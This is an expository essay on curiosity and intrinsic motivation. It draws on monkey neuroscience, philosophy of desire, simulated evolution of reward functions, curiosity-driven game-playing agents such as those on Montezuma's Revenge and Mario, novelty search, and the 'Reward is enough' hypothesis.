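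Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally calculates values, meaning single numbers that can be used to compare any two things. They repeat the economist Milton Friedman's example of a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he had worked out the geometry, though he knows none. People may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of fixed values can produce. Neurons that seem to signal value could instead be signalling attention or a planned movement, since those signals also tend to be stronger when an option is better.

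Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn directly what to do. A monkey could become more inclined to look at the informative colour without calculating what it is worth. More recent recordings from monkeys give this some support. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to whichever feature of an option the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other features.

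The habenula results are harder to explain this way, because neurons there reflected so many features, each in proportion to its effect on choice. Stimulation might still have discouraged the choice directly, without lowering any value. Even if Hayden and Niv are right, something has to strengthen the monkey's inclination to look at the informative colour. Their argument is stronger against a stored value for information than against a reward signal that teaches the monkey to seek it.

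### Does a reward signal make curiosity instrumental?

A sceptic who says that people do crosswords only for the enjoyment could also say that the monkeys want only the reward, and want information as a means to it. The wide definition of reward as anything that promotes approach, which *Seeking motivation and reward* also uses, does not refute this. It counts information as a reward simply because monkeys keep choosing it, whatever they want it for.

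Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered a similar argument in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), that people want things only for the pleasure they bring. He replied that people with no appetite for food itself would get no more pleasure from eating it than from swallowing a stone. The pleasure depends on already wanting the food, so the appetite must be for the food and not for the pleasure. Similarly, someone who is pleased to learn how a trick works must first have wanted to know.

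The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1992 that Butler's argument does not refute hedonism. A person might want food, and enjoy it because she wanted it, but still want it only as a way to get pleasure. Another problem is that some pleasures need no earlier desire. C. D. Broad gave the example of the smell of violets, and a surprising fact overheard on a bus can please in the same way. Butler's argument shows that pleasure in an answer does not make curiosity selfish or instrumental, but it doesn't prove that people ever want answers for their own sake.

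The balloon players are a more direct problem for hedonism. They often chose to look even though they tended to feel worse afterwards, and dozens of balloons gave them plenty of chances to learn this. A hedonist can reply that not looking would have felt even worse on those occasions. Lau and colleagues can't rule this out, because the players decided for themselves when to look.

A reward signal may help cause the monkey to want information without being something the monkey wants, and it is not the same as pleasure. Monkeys do work for direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons, but the stimulation may create a new desire rather than reveal an existing one. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* found activity in reward-related brain regions when people chose to see images of death or violence. It warns against concluding that the choice was rewarding, since these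 regions take part in many other processes.

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that to desire something intrinsically is to represent it as a reward. He means that when the brain represents the thing as happening, this tends to drive the signal that controls reward-based learning. The person need not think of the thing as a reward. Schroeder treats pleasure and the urge to act as usual effects of a desire, not as the desire itself. On this view, a reward signal cannot turn an intrinsic desire into an instrumental one, because the link to that signal makes the desire intrinsic.

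On this theory, the monkeys intrinsically desire information if learning the answer drives the reward signal in its own right, but if early news attracts them only because it sometimes predicts a big drink, they intrinsically desire water. The dopamine response to the informative colour would look much the same in both cases.

One objection to Schroeder is that learning seems to be a result of desire, not what desire consists of. Imagine someone whose brain injury has destroyed her reward-learning signal. She still goes to the kitchen when hungry, enjoys her dinner and is disappointed if the fridge is empty. She seems to want food, but Schroeder's theory implies that she does not. He could answer that such a person would be hard to find, since damage to the dopamine system usually affects movement and motivation too. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge also disputes the science behind the theory,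 arguing that dopamine mainly makes rewards attractive and is not needed to learn about them.

Another question is whether a monkey can want knowledge in particular. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that an animal with no concept of knowledge cannot desire it. In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) replies that the animal only needs to be able to feel surprise. Creatures like us learn when events violate our expectations, so an appetite for surprise amounts to a desire to gain knowledge. The dopamine recordings fit this proposal only in part. The monkeys' neurons fired more for the informative colour, which signalled that a surprise was coming, but when the surprise came they fired more only if the news was good.

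## Simulated evolution of reward functions

If a monkey's brain rewards it for information that brings no extra water, evolution is presumably part of the reason. We can't rerun the evolution of monkeys to find out why, but in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) gave simple simulated learners thousands of reward functions and checked which led to the most successful lives.

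### Judging a reward function by a whole life

Each simulated agent learns to get more of whatever its reward function rewards. The researchers judge it by its fitness, which they compute from its entire life. In their experiments, fitness is the number of meals eaten, a stand-in for the number of offspring. The agent never receives this score, so it cannot learn from it. The researchers then look for the reward function that produces the fittest agents on average:

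r* = arg max 𝔼[F(h)], where r ∈ R, e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

R is the set of candidate reward functions, and P gives the probability of each environment e. A(r) is agent A learning from reward function r. The agent's life in e produces a history h, the record of everything it perceived and did, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. 𝔼 is the average over environments and over chance events within a life. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average fitness.

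Some candidate reward functions reward the agent only for eating, which is the measure of fitness here. The optimal reward function can't do worse than these, because the search includes them. If it does better than they do, evolution should favour rewards for other things too.

The researchers tried many reward functions and kept the best. This search was only loosely like evolution, because it had no parents, offspring or mutations.

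### Opening empty boxes

In the first experiment, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two of the four corners contain a box. The boxes' positions are fixed during each life but differ between lives. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step, and any food inside escapes unless the agent eats it immediately. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The agent counts as hungry except just after a meal.

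In one version, agents lived for 10,000 steps, and closed boxes always held food. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first half. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes (open, half-open or closed), regardless of where the boxes were.

In the second version, the best reward function gave 0.5 just after a meal if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. It gave −0.01 when the agent was hungry and a box was half-open, and −0.05 when the agent was hungry and neither box was half-open. Opening a box, even an empty one, therefore removed most of the hunger penalty for one step. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and learning the way between them. When food appeared, they were ready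 to eat it, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes contained food.

The best reward function also made agents run back and forth between the boxes, which got them more food than waiting for one box to close. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often but neglected to eat.

This case is clearer than that of Harlow's monkeys because the researchers know the agents' whole history. No box contained food during the first half of the agents' lives, so they cannot have learned to like opening boxes by associating it with eating.

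However, exploration does not always need its own reward. The best reward function based only on fitness gave a small penalty for every hungry step. Because the agent's value estimates all start near zero, actions it has tried soon look worse than those it has not. It then tries something new, which an observer could easily mistake for curiosity.

### A bird that cannot see the worm

The second experiment puts a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans with a model of the world that it builds by counting what has followed each action. But the model uses only what the bird currently perceives, so it doesn't track which corridors the bird has just found empty.

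The reward functions had two parts:

r = β₁ × (1 after a meal, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, and β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each part. The second part is 0 if the bird repeats an action immediately, 0.5 if it repeats it after two steps, and 0.95 after 20, so the bird gets more reward for actions it has not taken recently.

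| Reward function | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on neglected actions (β₂) | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With a reward only for eating, birds typically ate one worm and then got stuck, because their model led them to expect food where they had found it before. They ate most with a reward function that rewarded exploring more than eating, which made them search the corridors systematically. It gave them 0.147 for eating a worm, but 0.49 for an action they had last taken just two steps earlier.

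### Why a reward for fitness alone does badly

An agent rewarded only for eating could eventually learn the best way to get food if it had unlimited time in an unchanging world. The agents with boxes did not live long enough to do this. More time would not have helped the birds, because their model left out information they needed.

A temporary bonus for exploring would not have solved these problems either. Engineers sometimes speed up learning with "shaping rewards", which do not change which behaviour is best in the long run and have less influence as the agent learns. But the agents with boxes had to keep playing through 10,000 steps without food, and the birds had to explore all their lives.

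Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the benefit depends on an agent's limits. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Birds that could plan eight steps ahead, the most the task ever required, gained nothing from an extra reward for neglected actions. Birds that could not plan at all moved randomly whatever their reward function. Birds between these extremes benefited greatly from the extra reward, sometimes as much as from planning two steps further ahead.

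Sorg and his co-authors also gave the bird that cannot see the worm a memory of which corridors it had searched. With this memory, it ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the bird without memory that had the best reward function. The reward for neglected actions therefore partly made up for the lack of memory.

A different limitation can favour the opposite of curiosity. In another experiment, the bird could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room, so it predicted poorly there. The best reward function strongly penalised situations that the bird predicted badly, and the bird learned to go around the room instead of through it. It ate more than six times as many worms as a bird rewarded only for eating.

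*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes the opposite approach of rewarding agents directly for the survival and spread of their genes. An agent gets 1 for each birth and −1 for each death, weighted by how many genes it shares with the agent that was born or died. If Singh and his co-authors are right, agents with short lives or poor models should often do better with rewards for more immediate outcomes.

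### Wanting something for its own sake

The framework explains how a creature can want something for its own sake even though the desire evolved because it once served fitness. The researchers use the fitness score to choose which reward function to keep, but the agent learns only from the rewards.

It is less clear that these agents want anything. They are tables of numbers and simple planning programs, and the researchers supplied their reward functions. The experiments show how selection could produce a lasting reward for play, but not that such a reward is enough for a motive.

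The simulations searched only over reward functions, so they do not show that evolution had to use rewards. Sloman (2009) argues in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* that evolution could build in mechanisms that create goals directly, without the animal expecting or getting a reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis accept in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that their approach leaves out instinctive behaviour that needs no learning.

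### Where extrinsic reward ends

These experiments give a concrete basis for Barto's view, which Singh and the other co-authors share, that extrinsic and intrinsic reward differ only in degree. The search selected the rewards for eating and for opening boxes because both raised fitness. Even sex is only a means to reproductive success, though a more direct one than childhood play.

An earlier experiment supports this. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto placed food in one corner of the grid and water in another. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Only reward functions that penalised thirst did better than the best one based on eating alone. The best penalty was small, because agents penalised more heavily for thirst spent too much time drinking. We would normally call water an extrinsic reward, but here it contributed to fitness as indirectly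 as opening boxes did.

*Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) suggests instead that extrinsic motivations measure material resources and intrinsic ones measure knowledge. This distinction works well for food and novelty, but a reward for opening an empty box seems to measure neither material resources nor knowledge.

The difference in degree concerns how a reward came to exist. The distinction between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means is still clear. Walking towards a box has value only because the agent has learned that a reward follows, whereas opening the box is rewarding from the start. By that standard, eating is as much an end in itself for the agent as play is.

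### Making the explanation testable

People can easily invent an evolutionary story for almost any drive, so Brown's objection to explanations that fit whatever an animal does also applies here. The framework has the same problem because it can produce both curiosity and avoidance of the unpredictable.

The researchers also designed worlds in which play would be useful. They put food in the boxes halfway through life, chose a closing rate that made running between boxes worthwhile, and offered the bird a reward for neglected actions because they expected it to help. These experiments show that selection can favour such rewards, but not that it did so in monkeys.

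In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to produce rewards from an agent's whole history, adjusting it over many lifetimes to improve the agent's performance. When each lifetime had a hidden goal that stayed in one place throughout, the network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to stop. When agents could collect three objects, one of them always harmful, the network's rewards encouraged them to try the two whose value was uncertain and avoid the harmful one. Curiosity emerged where there was something useful to learn, even though no one had designed a reward for novelty.

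An evolutionary explanation is more convincing if it predicts which animals should lack a drive. Sorg's results suggest that a built-in reward for exploring should matter less to animals that can remember and plan well enough to find food without it. Biologists would also need to show that the strength of the drive varies between animals, that this variation is partly inherited, and that it affects survival or reproduction as predicted.

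Research on great tits, a European songbird, meets some of these conditions. In 2003 Piet Drent and colleagues reported breeding fast and slow explorers over four generations, which showed that the difference was partly heritable. In 2004 Niels Dingemanse and colleagues found that exploration speed was related to survival in the wild, but in opposite directions for males and females, and that the pattern reversed between years. This is good evidence that selection acts on exploration, but it doesn't show that the birds find novelty rewarding, because fast explorers may just be less afraid.

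Evolution can also produce drives that are not very useful. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population in which agents were born, died and inherited their parents' reward functions with mutations. Rewards for eating evolved reliably. Rewards for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative and one strongly positive, even though a strong reward for movement could make agents too active to forage efficiently.

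### When a motive outlasts its function

If the boxes never contained food again, the agent would keep opening them, because its reward function would still reward opening them and learning would only make it better at getting that reward. By contrast, a habit learned purely to get food would eventually fade. The liking for boxes would disappear only if the reward function changed, which in nature usually takes generations.

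People's liking for sugar, for example, probably helped our ancestors choose ripe fruit, and it now contributes to tooth decay. Some California ground squirrels still treat snakes as a threat, although their populations have lived without rattlesnakes for tens of thousands of years, according to work by the psychologist Richard Coss.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the best reward function keeps changing, because other agents are learning too and their behaviour affects everyone's fitness. How far an agent's rewards lag behind the best function depends on how quickly they can change. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures had reward functions that changed while they learned, and they abandoned a behaviour that had been rewarding but was harmful in the long run.

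A motive can also stop being useful because the agent improves. If the forgetful bird gained a good memory but kept its old reward function, it would presumably make unnecessary detours to take actions it had neglected.

### From evolution to training

Training can also leave an AI system with dispositions that no longer do what they were selected for. A model whose training rewarded thorough investigation might keep investigating when a user needs a quick answer. But we cannot infer from the evolutionary simulations whether this would be a goal or just a habit, because the simulations give each agent a reward function to learn from, whereas training adjusts a language model's weights directly.

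Behaviour that persists without reward is, on its own, weak evidence that a deployed model has a goal. *Value Internalization* (2024) simulated learners whose caregiver stopped rewarding them. An ordinary reinforcement learner lost the behaviour it had learned, but one that had built an internal model of the caregiver's rewards kept it. A deployed language model with fixed weights cannot unlearn behaviour this way, so its behaviour could persist whether or not it had an internal reward.

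A better test is to change the means of reaching the goal. Zheng's team reversed the controls in the world with three objects, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. New agents that learned from the trained reward function still did well, because it specified what to aim for, while agents that started with a policy from the old world did poorly, since that policy was mostly about how to move. Similarly, if a language model that seems to enjoy investigating loses its usual search tool and finds another way to investigate, that is some evidence of a goal. The comparison is imperfect, because Zheng's agents had a whole lifetime of training to adapt.

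If the model has a goal, its developers may have chosen it for reasons of their own. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, explain that designers can benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from theirs, and hand-designed curiosity rewards are one way to do this. The model could still pursue such a goal for its own sake, just as a monkey's interest in a puzzle is its own even though its curiosity evolved.

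## Game-playing agents rewarded for curiosity

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a learning program with a hand-written reward for curiosity. One part of the program, the predictor, learned to predict what the program would perceive next. Another part, the controller, chose the actions, and the worse the predictor did, the more reward the controller got. In its simplest form, the rule is one line long:

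r = ‖x̂ − x‖²

Here x̂ is the prediction, x is what actually happened, and the reward r grows with the distance between them. A controller that maximises this reward will go where the predictor still makes mistakes, which gives the predictor something to learn from. Once the predictor predicts a place accurately, the reward there disappears and the controller moves on. An observer who can't see the code would see a program that explores, appears to get bored and explores again, without any external reward.

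### A coin that never becomes boring

The rule fails when the predictor makes errors it cannot learn to reduce. Suppose the program watches repeated tosses of a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. If it always predicts p, its squared error is (1 − p)² for heads and p² for tails, which averages 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 on every toss. Anything the program can learn to predict will eventually give less reward than that, so it should end up watching the coin. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, because a screen full of static would trap the program in the same way.

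Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, explains how he changed the rule in 1991 to reward improvement instead of error. A simple version is

r = E(old) − E(new)

where E(old) is the predictor's error before its latest learning and E(new) is its error afterwards, both measured on the same data. For the coin, both are 0.25, so the reward is zero. If a lamp switches on and off in turn, the error might fall from 0.25 to 0 as the predictor learns the pattern. The program would collect 0.25 in total and then have no reason to stay. Schmidhuber also imagines a room of red boxes, each with a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes full of static. A program rewarded for learning progress only has to learn to open the next red box.

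This rule also seems closer to what interests people. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) cites experiments in which infants preferred sights and sounds of intermediate complexity to very simple or very complex ones. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) reports that the approach could beat random exploration in a small artificial world with some randomness. But measuring progress properly means testing the old and new predictors on everything the program has seen, which soon takes too much computation. For large problems, many engineers went back to prediction error and looked for other ways to deal with the noise.

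### Playing without a score

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, changed what the program has to predict. Their example of useless noise is leaves moving in a breeze. A program that predicts every pixel will never get the leaves right, though they make no difference to it. The researchers therefore trained a network to look at two successive screens and work out which action the agent had taken in between. To do this, the network needs to notice the things the agent's actions change, and it can ignore the leaves. Its summary of a screen s is written φ(s). A second network predicts the next summary from the current one and the action, and its error is the reward:

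r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next screen, φ̂(s′) is the predicted summary, and η sets the size of the reward.

They tested this curiosity module in a maze from the game Doom, where the only outside reward was for finding a vest at least 350 steps away. Neither an agent without curiosity nor one that predicted pixels ever found it. The agent with the new module succeeded in 66% of runs, but each method was run only three times. In an easier version of the maze, it succeeded every time even when white noise covered 40% of its view.

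The researchers also let an agent play *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward except curiosity. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, presumably because dying kept it from seeing new parts of the game. A pit 38% of the way through stopped it, because jumping across required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, extended the test to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They hid the score and the end-of-game signal from the agents. The end-of-game signal can reveal what the designers want, since an agent that gets 1 point for each moment it stays alive will score well in some games. Even so, the curious agents scored higher than random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the agents summarised the screen. With more computing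 power, an agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When one curious agent controlled both sides in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as more are knocked out, so an agent that seeks surprises has a reason to keep hitting them. It also has a reason to avoid losing, which brings back the full wall it has seen many times, so anyone watching would think it was trying to win.

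Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents did well because game designers put new things where they want players to go. In some games, where novelty had little to do with points, curious agents did worse than random play. The high scores therefore depend partly on how games are designed, and rewarding curiosity might produce much less useful behaviour in a world that nobody had designed to be interesting.

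The researchers also built the noisy television by putting a TV in a maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The TV drastically slowed the agent's learning to reach the goal, even with Pathak's method of summarising the screen. That method filters out noise the agent can't affect, but here the agent was causing the noise. A change of channel is good evidence of which action the agent took, so training should lead the network to keep the TV in its summary.

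### Montezuma's Revenge

Later that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to reward novelty without predicting the future at all. They took a neural network f with random weights and never trained it. It turns each screen x into a list of meaningless numbers, but always the same numbers for the same screen. A second network, f̂, learns to copy its output on the screens the agent has seen. The reward is

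r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network copies the output well for familiar screens and poorly for new ones, so its error measures novelty. An agent watching repeated coin tosses sees only two pictures, heads and tails. The second network soon learns to copy the output for both, so the reward falls towards zero even though the next toss is still unpredictable.

They tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 game about exploring an underground maze for keys and treasure. The game was notoriously hard for learning programs because even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. One agent with no access to the score found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents given both the score and the novelty reward averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a novelty reward.

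An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen had an average score of only 400. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's last action at random moments, so that agents couldn't memorise a route. As a result, an agent at the edge of a room could not tell whether its next step would take it through. The error-seeking agent went back and forth between two rooms because the crossing stayed unpredictable and kept producing reward. The researchers had unintentionally created a "noisy television" problem, in which a source of randomness holds a curious agent's attention.

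Later methods have surpassed these results. In 2019 a method called Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on the game by recording the places it had reached, returning to one of them and exploring from there, though it relied on reloading saved positions. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which combined random network distillation with a reward for novelty within a single game, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari test. Researchers have kept modifying random network distillation, as in *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), which also trains the first network. Others use it as a ready-made component. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), for example, adds it to an agent to study forgetting. Engineers have also tried curiosity rewards on robots and in training language models.

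### Novelty search

All these agents still learn from a reward. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) and evolved simulated robots that got no reward during their lives. Each robot had a small neural network that steered it through a maze, and new networks were mutated versions of earlier ones. The usual way to pick parents is to choose the robots that finish closest to the goal. Lehman and Stanley instead chose those that finished somewhere new, using the score

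ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where x is the robot's final position and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among other robots, past and present. A robot that ends up far from where any other has been gets a high score.

In the harder of the two mazes, several dead ends came close to the goal, while the real route first led away from it. Selecting robots for closeness to the goal solved this maze in only 3 of 40 attempts, because robots in the dead ends scored best and became the parents of the next generation. Selecting at random solved it in 4 attempts, and selecting for novelty solved it in 39.

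This result depends on the maze being enclosed. An enclosed maze has a limited number of places to finish, so a search that keeps finding new ones will eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could reach new positions by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search nearly always failed. The result also depends on the experimenters' decision to measure novelty by a robot's final position. If they had used average speed instead, searching for novelty would have been of little help.

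The search process explored, but the individual robots had no curiosity. Each robot's network steered it, but nothing inside the robot measured novelty, and it did not learn during its life. The agents with evolved reward functions, by contrast, each had their own reward to learn from.

### Keeping as many paths open as possible

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, also set out to "abandon the idea of reward maximization". Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to make its future actions, and the situations they lead to, as varied as possible. At each step it gains

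r = −α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s, a)

The first term rewards unlikely actions, as Moreno-Bote's simulated ant was rewarded. The second term is larger when the action has an unlikely result, where p(s′|s, a) is the probability of that result. The weights α and β set how much each term matters.

Such an agent has to plan ahead rather than move at random, because once it dies it has no choices left and gains no more reward. Suppose it can choose freely among nine moves, which gives it a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2, per step, and has enough energy for ten more steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, wandering until it dies is worth about 17.6. If it instead spends five steps going straight to some food, gaining nothing on the way, and can then move freely for ever, its future is worth about 34. It should therefore eat, as a means to further movement.

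The researchers tried this in a simulated arena with four rooms and food in each. An agent that followed the principle (with β set to 0) stored up energy and regularly visited all four rooms. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near a single food source, even though it acted at random often enough that it lived no longer than the first agent. An agent that moved purely at random starved before it had seen much of the arena.

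Like the ant, this agent still maximises a reward, and it can still be drawn to randomness, such as a noisy television. In an experiment where one room moved agents about at random, agents with β above 0 were drawn to the room or avoided it depending on how far ahead they looked. Moreno-Bote and colleagues imagine a gambler who follows the principle and never leaves the casino because its roulette wheel has a vast number of possible bets.

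Their review fits several rival theories into roughly the same formula by changing the weight on surprising results. If the weight is negative, the agent prefers actions with predictable results, which is close to seeking control over its surroundings. If the weight is large and the "state" is what the agent knows, the agent seeks information. A noisy television could then trap it if it did not realise that there was nothing to learn from the noise.

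### Active inference

Another of these theories, active inference, does not use the word "reward". The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that animals act to make what they perceive match what they expect. An animal's needs are among its expectations. If a mammal expects a normal body temperature with 90% probability and freezing with 1%, freezing would surprise it, so it acts to avoid freezing. Friston's critics reply that such a creature should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in it would be surprising. Defenders answer that an animal that expects to eat and move about would be very surprised to be sitting in the dark. In later versions of the theory, agents also choose actions that they expect to reduce their uncertainty. This would give them a reason to explore, but not to keep watching tosses of a coin they know is fair.

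How much this differs from having a reward is debatable. Moreno-Bote and colleagues write the preference for expected states as log q(s′), where q(s′) is how strongly the animal expects to be in state s′, and count it as an extrinsic reward. In the example, being at a normal temperature is worth ln 0.9, or −0.11, and freezing is worth ln 0.01, or −4.6. A reward learner with those values would also keep warm. Because the same behaviour fits both theories, telling them apart would require evidence about how an animal's brain reaches its decisions.

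### A fish that gives up and tries again

Exploring well in a game does not show that a program explores as an animal does. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) compared several curiosity rewards with recordings from larval zebrafish. In the original experiment, Yu Mu and colleagues held each larva's head still while stripes moved past, as if a current were carrying it backwards. When they kept the larva's swimming from changing what it saw, it repeatedly struggled, gave up for a while, then tried again. As it failed, cells called astrocytes gradually built up calcium until they triggered a circuit that stopped the swimming.

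Keller and colleagues built a virtual fish and trained it in the same situation. They tried the curiosity module, random network distillation, learning progress, and a reward for situations where several predictors disagree. With each of these, the fish settled into either swimming or resting instead of switching steadily between them. Hadi reports in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* that Keller, in a talk on this work, also showed a swimming agent with the curiosity module that twitched its joints in place and ignored a nearby ball. The twitching of a body with many joints is hard enough to predict that the agent can earn its curiosity reward without going anywhere.

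The team's own reward uses two predictors. The first learns how swimming normally works and then stops learning, while the second keeps learning in the new situation. The mismatch ε between their predictions shows how strange the current situation is, and the reward is

r = |ε̂ − ε|

where ε̂ is a running average of recent mismatches. The virtual fish gains by moving from familiar to strange conditions or back again, and since the first predictor never changes, this reward does not wear off. With it, the fish alternated between swimming and resting as the real larvae did. Its network also matched the activity of their neurons and astrocytes about as well as one larva's brain matches another's.

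The match is less impressive than it sounds because, as Hadi points out, two patterns account for nearly all the brain activity during this behaviour, which makes that activity easy to predict. The curiosity module predicted about 60% of the activity while getting the behaviour wrong. Keller and colleagues also designed their reward with this behaviour in mind, added a penalty for effort, and trained the first predictor on a fish that had been rewarded for holding its position and then resting. The experiment shows that an intrinsic reward can reproduce an animal's pattern of trying and giving up, and that several popular ones don't. To show that real larvae compute anything like this reward, researchers would need to use it to predict how larvae behave in a new situation.

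### Is a curiosity bonus the same as interest?

The Mario agent dodged enemies without a score, but it received a reward at every step, computed from its prediction error. Someone who only watched it play might think it enjoyed the game for its own sake. If a programmer replaced the line that computes prediction error with one that reads the score, the same program would pursue the score instead. Few people would say that this edit removes any agency, so exploring without an outside reward is poor evidence of agency.

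An agent trained with a curiosity reward can explore without that reward and with its weights fixed, much as a deployed language model's are. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first Mario level and ran it on other levels without further training. It covered an average distance of 711 on the first level, 319 on the third, which looks similar, and 32 on the second, which is set at night. The change of colours was enough to make it fail, which suggests that it had learned a set of habits more than a goal it could pursue by other means.

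A natural objection is that an engineered bonus for surprise has nothing to do with interest in an activity. A pianist who loves a sonata may happily play it for the hundredth time, when it holds few surprises. The bonus rewards unpredictability from any source, so an agent that seeks prediction errors would leave *Super Mario Bros.* to watch repeated coin flips.

Once agents trained with random network distillation had collected all the points they could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or slipped between laser beams. This looks like enjoyment of a particular activity, but Burda and colleagues suggest that it results from the novelty reward. Dangerous moments are hard to reach, so they remain rare in an agent's experience and the reward for them stays high.

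One reply to the objection is that human curiosity may work the same way, with the reward set by evolution instead of an engineer. Besides the dopamine recordings from monkeys, Oudeyer and colleagues describe a study in which people read trivia questions in a scanner. The more curious they were about an answer, the more active their caudate was, and in a separate test they paid more for the answers they were most curious about. Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite a study of mice that explored an open space without any reward. Bursts of dopamine came at random moments, and a mouse became more likely to repeat whatever movement coincided with a burst. Its next movements also became more varied. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that the dopamine might be a reward for unlikely actions. But the bursts could also have strengthened those movements through ordinary reinforcement, with no curiosity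 involved.

Other evidence suggests that novelty can attract attention without being rewarding. In another experiment that Oudeyer and colleagues describe, monkeys saw new symbols, some of which meant that no reward was coming. The monkeys soon stopped licking in anticipation when those symbols appeared, but their eyes were still drawn to them dozens of trials later. People and animals also sometimes avoid new things, which a fixed bonus for novelty would not predict.

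Schroeder's theory of desire might imply that these agents intrinsically desire surprises, since surprises drive the signal they learn from. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt the theory. Curious humans can also plan, which these agents largely could not. The last room on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* lies behind two locked doors, and there are only four keys for six doors. A player who badly wanted to see that room would save two keys for it, but the agents nearly always used theirs on the first doors they reached.

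## The proposal that reward is enough to explain all goals

The Mario agent's reward was computed by a line of code that anyone can read. Monkeys and mathematicians have no such code, but some researchers think that rewards can explain everything they want too. Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Barto, proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

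Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that intelligence itself comes from maximising reward. This goes beyond the reward hypothesis, which is about whether a reward can express every goal. They claim that an agent pursuing almost any one reward, in a rich enough world, will need perception, language, social skill and most other abilities we call intelligent.

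### Squirrels, pebbles and curiosity

Suppose that a squirrel's only reward is for not being hungry. To maximise that reward, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them and remember where they are. It also has to bluff about its hiding places so that other squirrels don't rob them. Silver and colleagues argue that even an odd reward could lead to similarly varied behaviour. An agent that got 1 point for each round pebble it collected might study the tides, persuade people to help, or found a pebble-collecting company.

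"Reward is enough" explains knowledge in a similar way. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything, so some of its knowledge must be innate. But an early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and no brain could hold in advance the knowledge needed for every possible life, so the rest has to be learned. Social intelligence arises because other agents are part of the world, and an agent that can predict and influence them will usually get more reward.

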